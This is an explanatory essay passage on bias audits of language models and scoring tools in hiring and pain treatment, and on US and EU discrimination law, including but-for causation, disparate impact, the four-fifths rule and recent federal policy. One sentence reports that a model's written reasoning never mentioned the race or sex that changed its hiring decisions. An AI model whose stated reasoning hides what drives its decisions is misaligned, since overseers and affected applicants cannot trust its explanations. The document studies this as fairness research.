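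Some of that instability may have nothing to do with names. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent it, so one changed answer does not establish that the name affected the result for that applicant. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs with nothing altered, and in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances. An auditor has to measure this background rate and compare it with the rate of change when names are swapped.

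#### Why the audits disagree

The wording around a résumé can matter more than the name on it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and, with simple prompts, found almost no gap in interview rates between groups. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interviews at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates. Gaps across all settings reached 12 points, and every gap favoured Black or female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

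Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect it. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller differences by race and sex. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, candidates with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, and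 the difference in shortlisting rates was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran found little difference between groups with minimal prompts, as did Karvonen and Marks with simple ones. Gao and colleagues used prompts that named the firm, job and location, and the gaps they found mostly lie between the other two sets of results. The audits used different models and résumés, so context may not fully explain the differences. But finding little difference with a bare prompt is poor evidence about a system that an employer runs with a page of company text.

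Results may also depend on how the question is asked. When *FAIRE* (2025) had models rank candidates, GPT-4o placed women higher, with an average rank of 1.15 against 1.50 for men. Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed men higher, at 1.11 against 1.89 for women, whereas Karvonen and Marks, who also tested that model, found only gaps in favour of women. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that being first on a list had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, and that their largest demographic difference was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that position matters more.

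Their audit also shows how easily a name swap can give a misleading result. With reworded instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but this was because the allocation had put Black names on weaker applications. When the same applications were compared, ratings were 0.01 points lower with Black names.

#### Whether a name stands for race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with other ways of indicating race. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. Some requests stated the user's race and sex. Others included a name, used African American English, or followed an earlier conversation with a Black or white user. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least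 two of these cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which racial group did better.

Names usually produced gaps close to zero, perhaps partly because the models often didn't connect them with race. Asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of users whom the prompt described as Black, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. A null result from a name swap could therefore mean that a model treats people equally once it infers their race, or that it didn't infer their race at all. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that most models showed less net bias when a name replaced an explicit label.

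A cue can also change a model's answer without the model inferring the user's race. OLMo2-7B never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its answers than in any other model's, including 8% more favourable answers on one topic and 8% less favourable ones on another. This effect would affect Black users who write in that dialect, but calling it the model's response to race would misdescribe how it arises.

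Karvonen and Marks have better evidence that a cue works through race. They removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers then used separate, invented scenarios to measure how the internal activity of four open models differed, on average, between texts about Black people and texts about white people. When they moved the activity for each résumé to the midpoint of that difference, the college gap fell to 2.5 points or less. Prestige alone would not explain why an adjustment for race derived from unrelated texts removed most of the effect.

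Medical audits show a similar change over time. Researchers found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and sex. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 newer models, indicating the patient's identity with a label or a name. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Differences in rated pain were within one point on a ten-point scale. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so the evidence against a difference is much stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%.

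### Whether individual shifts add up to the group gap

If flip tests on individual files added up to the disparity between groups, an auditor could divide a gap into the decisions that produced it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, says that they do. The method sets a candidate's protected attributes, and any fields the auditor lists as close proxies, to the values of the advantaged group. It then scores the file again:

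Shift = actual score − score with the protected fields changed

A negative shift means the protected fields lowered the score. The method flags the decision if the change moves the candidate across the cut-off.

Barach's proof assumes a linear score, in which each field adds its value times a fixed weight w. Averaging the shifts in each group then gives

Mean shift in A − mean shift in B = Σ w × (mean in A − mean in B), summed over the protected fields

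The full gap in scores is the same sum taken over all fields. The shifts therefore add up to the protected fields' share of the gap, which is the whole gap only if the other fields contribute nothing.

Suppose the screening tool gave everyone 20 points, plus 50 for experience and 10 for belonging to A. The average scores would be 60 in A and 35 in B. Every file from B would have a shift of −10 and every file from A a shift of zero, so the shifts would account for 10 points of the 25-point gap and experience for the other 15.

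The gap in selection rates also differs from the gap in scores, because it depends on the cut-off. Changing the group field shifts scores identically whatever the cut-off, but the effect on decisions varies. With a cut-off of 65, the tool selects everyone with experience, which is 60% of A and 30% of B, and changing the field alters no decision. With a cut-off of 75, it selects only A's experienced applicants, so the rates are 60% and zero, and changing the field would get all 300 of B's experienced applicants selected.

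Barach's results show the same problem. The paper trained its own scoring models on US census incomes and on the COMPAS data.

| Data and attribute | Mean shift, advantaged group | Mean shift, disadvantaged group | Gap in favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | +7.49 | −7.95 | 17.0 points |
| Census, race | +3.55 | −4.32 | 8.7 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.00 | −1.21 | 27.2 points |

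The dataset with the largest gap in decisions has the smallest shifts, although Barach says the results follow one pattern. The shift per percentage point of the gap is about 0.9 points in the census data and 0.04 in COMPAS. The shifts have the same sign as the gaps, which is a much weaker finding than that the shifts reproduce the disparity.

The men's average of +7.49 is also puzzling, because "male" is already the advantaged value and resetting the sex field cannot change a man's score. The increase must come from the race and age fields, which the method resets at the same time, or from a different baseline than the one the paper describes. Either way, the difference between men and women in the table is not simply an effect of the sex field.

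Linearity also matters for individual explanations, because the scoring models are logistic regressions, whose predicted probabilities are not linear in the inputs. In Barach's worked example, changing the protected fields would raise a candidate's score by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3. The linear explanation attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of only 21.5.

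The method is more useful for finding decisions to review. In the census data, 0.9% of people would have got a favourable decision if their protected fields had been different. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these people, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the same rescoring both ranks the cases and defines which people were harmed, but the ranking still helps a reviewer with limited time find those cases.

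Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable decisions from 0.078 to 0.449. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to fields such as education and working hours, which the method treats as merit and does not change. Barach describes the audit as "model based, not causal". More precisely, its causal claims are about the scoring program, not about why women's hours or education differ from men's.

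## Whether discrimination law asks for a cause or a comparison of rates

In the United States, an applicant from group B whom the screening tool rejected could bring two kinds of claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Disparate treatment means that the employer treated her worse because of her group. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, such as scoring work records, harms her group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. Both claims have a causal element, but only disparate treatment involves asking how the employer would have treated her if she had belonged to a different group.

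### Disparate treatment and the but-for test

Title VII forbids an employer to reject or dismiss someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The leading interpretation of that phrase is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about three workers fired for being gay or transgender. The Supreme Court held that "because of" refers to but-for causation, and described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. For example, one driver's running a red light and another's failure to signal may both be but-for causes of a collision. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to a second reason for its decision.

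The test applies to individuals, so an employer cannot defend itself by showing that it treats men and women fairly overall. The Court relied on two earlier cases. In one, a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age, and the fact that it favoured women overall did not excuse it. In the other, an employer broke the law by making women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average, even though the statistic was accurate. Equal selection rates would not clear an employer of disparate treatment either. Plečko and Bareinboim's start-up, which disfavours young women and older men equally, would be liable to both groups.

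Three months before *Bostock*, the Court applied but-for causation to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*, a Black-owned media company sued after Comcast declined to carry its channels. The Court held unanimously that the plaintiff had to show that Comcast would have agreed to carry them but for race. In *Comcast v. NAAAOM*, Samp (2020), who had filed a brief in the case, approved of the decision and noted that but-for causation is the traditional standard for tort claims. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, argues, however, that the Court's practice of reading any causal wording as a but-for requirement is new and was not settled until 2020.

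If the screening tool reads the group field, a flip test would reverse only a quarter of the rejections among B's experienced applicants. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a rejected applicant could not rely on that overall figure and would need the result for her own file. Applicants whose rejections were not reversed would fail the but-for test, even though the tool marked them down too. Since 1991, Title VII has also let workers win by proving that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor", although they get no damages and no job if the employer shows it would have made the same decision anyway. *Comcast* rules out this easier route for claims under the 1866 law.

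### A man married to a man

The result of a but-for test can depend on what else changes along with a person's sex. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, begins with an example from the oral argument in *Bostock*. A man and a woman each tell their employer that they have just married Bill, and the employer fires only the man. He can compare himself with the woman who married Bill, but the employer may prefer to compare him with a woman who married a woman.

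| Employee | Spouse | Same-sex marriage | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (the complainant) | Man | Yes | Yes |
| Woman | Man | No | No |
| Woman | Woman | Yes | Yes |

Write s for the employee's sex, p for the spouse's sex and r for whether the marriage is same-sex. We can then state the employer's rule in two ways:

Fire if s = p

Fire if r = yes

In the first version, changing s while keeping p fixed reverses the decision. In the second, s does not appear, so changing it while keeping r fixed makes no difference. Both versions result in the same dismissals. We can't choose between them by changing one thing at a time, because what counts as one thing depends on whether we describe the man as married to a man or as in a same-sex marriage.

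Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff (2022) argue in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* that the Court's but-for reasoning is ambiguous and comes from misapplying principles of tort law. They also warn that such reasoning tends to limit the reach of antidiscrimination law. The table supports this warning, because a court that chose the other comparator could have used the same test to rule against Bostock. Kohler-Hausmann treats discrimination as a thick concept. On this view, choosing the comparator requires an account of what sex means in a society and why acting on it is wrong.

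The Court's best defence is its example of an employer with a policy of firing gay employees. At an office party, an employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. The employee will be fired if she is a woman, but not if he is a man. Susan is a woman in either case, so the comparison changes only one person. To keep the marriage same-sex, we would have to replace Susan with a man as well. This is a good reason to prefer the first comparator for marriages, but a weaker one when the employer objects to an attraction, because "attracted to men" and "attracted to the same sex" both describe a single person.

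Cases on interracial marriage also support the first comparator. US courts have held that an employer who fires a white employee for marrying a Black person discriminates by race. The employer could answer that it would also fire a Black employee for marrying a white person, which is the same argument as using a woman married to a woman as the comparator. Critics can say that judges reject this answer because they know the history of laws against interracial marriage. That history probably explains why the result seems obvious, but judges can reach it by applying the but-for test, without agreeing on a theory of race.

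The test works less well for an employer who fires only bisexual people. If a bisexual man were instead a woman attracted to both sexes, he would still be bisexual and would still be fired. One reply, suggested by the Court's reasoning, is that the employer has two sex-based rules, one against men who are attracted to men and one against women who are attracted to women. Changing the man's sex frees him from the first rule but exposes him to the second. But-for tests often fail when a second sufficient cause would produce the same result, and the motivating-factor standard fits such cases better.

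The Court imagines two employees whom the employer sees as "materially identical in all respects" except for their sex, and compares how the employer responds to each, as a résumé experiment does. This comparison doesn't require the man to have lived his life as a woman.

### The four-fifths rule

Disparate impact entered US law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

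In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The screening tool would have to select 400 of B's applicants instead of 285 to raise the ratio from 0.57 to 0.8.

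The rule is a rough guide, and the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer selects 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily produce it. If it selects 500 of 1,000 and 410 of 1,000, the ratio is 0.82, but chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in 10,000. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another has a selection ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the second group five times as often as the first.

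### The stages of a case

A low ratio does not establish that an employer broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three stages of a disparate impact case under the statute:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
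3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Suppose the screening tool uses experience and work records but not group. The ratio of 0.57 helps the applicant at the first stage. At the second, the employer needs evidence about the job, which under the Guidelines could be data showing that its selection criteria predict or correlate with important parts of the work. The employer does not know how rejected applicants would have performed, but it could compare the performance of existing staff with and without unbroken work records.

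At the third stage, the applicant could propose that the employer stop using work records and select 66.7% of experienced applicants and 16.8% of inexperienced applicants in each group. The employer would still hold 785 interviews.

| Selection rule | A's rate | B's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and work record | 50% | 28.5% | 0.57 |
| Experience only | 46.7% | 31.8% | 0.68 |
| Lottery | 39.25% | 39.25% | 1.00 |

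If people selected by experience alone did the job equally well and the employer still refused to change the tool, the applicant should win, even though the new ratio is also below four-fifths. The lottery has the best ratio, but it would not be an equally effective alternative if experience matters to the job.

An employer who tries to improve the ratio can create a disparate treatment claim. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. Setting a lower cut-off for B's applicants would be riskier, because Title VII has expressly forbidden different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. Even dropping work records for everyone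 may be risky, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

### What the practice has to cause

The causal claim at the first stage is about the employer's practice. The table above compares three selection rules applied to the same 2,000 people, whose groups stay the same. Even Holland counts a selection rule as a possible treatment, so someone who denies that race can be a cause can still accept every causal claim required in a disparate impact case.

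The claim still requires more than a raw gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers held most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery jobs, and white workers held most of its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that these figures alone were not enough and that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practices responsible. Similarly, finding that 80% of the employer's existing staff belong to A would not show that the screening tool had produced the imbalance.

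The Office of Legal Counsel now insists that the practice itself, rather than "external factors", must cause the disparity. This is reasonable if it means that the effects of the employer's advertising should not be attributed to a tool. But 15 points of the screening tool's gap are associated with a difference in experience that the employer may have done nothing to create. If that difference counts as an external factor, most of the gap no longer counts toward the claim. *Griggs* would then be doubtful too, because Duke Power did not run the schools its applicants had attended. *Bostock*'s account of causation supports a broader reading, since it allows an event such as a collision to have two but-for causes. A disparity can also have two, in this case unequal experience and a rule that rewards experience.

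### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires some employers to publish a comparison of rates if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and each category's selection rate and impact ratio, which is the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses.

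The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the wider categories. Suppose half of each group's applicants to the screening tool are women. The tool selects 250 women and 250 men from A, but 100 women and 185 men from B. B's overall ratio is still 0.57, but it is 0.40 for B's women and 0.74 for B's men.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If 500 applicants from each of groups A and B score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1. The employer might then interview the 200 highest scorers, of whom 150 belong to A and 50 to B. B's ratio for interviews would be 0.33, but the employer need not publish it.

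The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age, disability, applicants' qualifications or evidence that the tool predicts performance. The published figures can support the first stage of a disparate impact case, but they provide no evidence on the other two stages. They also cannot show disparate treatment, because they would be the same whether the screening tool used the group field, work records or names.

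### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU directives similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation", so the other person can be hypothetical. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

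The EU has no four-fifths rule. The word "would" in its definition of indirect discrimination also allows a claimant to argue from the nature of a practice before anyone has collected figures, though statistics can still matter. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of British men and 68.9% of British women had worked long enough to qualify for protection against unfair dismissal. Applying an earlier definition, the Court of Justice thought this difference too small on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's, 0.89, would also have passed the four-fifths rule.

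Under Title VII, the applicant has to prove that a less harmful alternative would be equally effective, whereas an EU employer that must show its practice is necessary has to address such alternatives as part of its defence. Under the EU rule, the employer in the screening tool example would have to explain why it could not do without work records.

A Bulgarian case shows how far this approach can depart from asking what would happen if one person's attribute changed. An electricity company put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained because she could not read her meter. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the rules against ethnic discrimination. Her meter would have been just as high if she had been Roma, so a but-for test that changed only her ethnicity would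 not have detected discrimination, though one that changed the ethnic make-up of the district might have.

### US policy since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, although Congress has not changed Title VII. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed all agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority and required a review of pending cases that relied on them. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds.

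The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026, at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concludes that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards racial quotas. Under the opinion, disparate impact is only a way of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. The opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as presumptively job-related, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement the executive order.

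This reading would change the screening tool case mainly at the second stage. The employer could defend its use of work records by giving a plausible reason for it, without data on performance, and the applicant would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective and no more costly. A ratio of 0.57 would still be enough to start the inquiry but would seldom help the applicant much after that. The National Women's Law Center (2026) objects that the administration is encouraging employers to ignore the harm their policies cause. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts in *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of such intent.

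Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* holds that it binds only the EEOC. Other agencies have made similar changes anyway. In July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

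On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. The agency's published agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC said its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

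Workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private and state-law claims, and that courts can reject its reasoning. Local Law 144 also still requires its published ratios. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparate impact. An employer that stopped testing could still be sued by private claimants, who can seek its selection records and calculate the ratio themselves.
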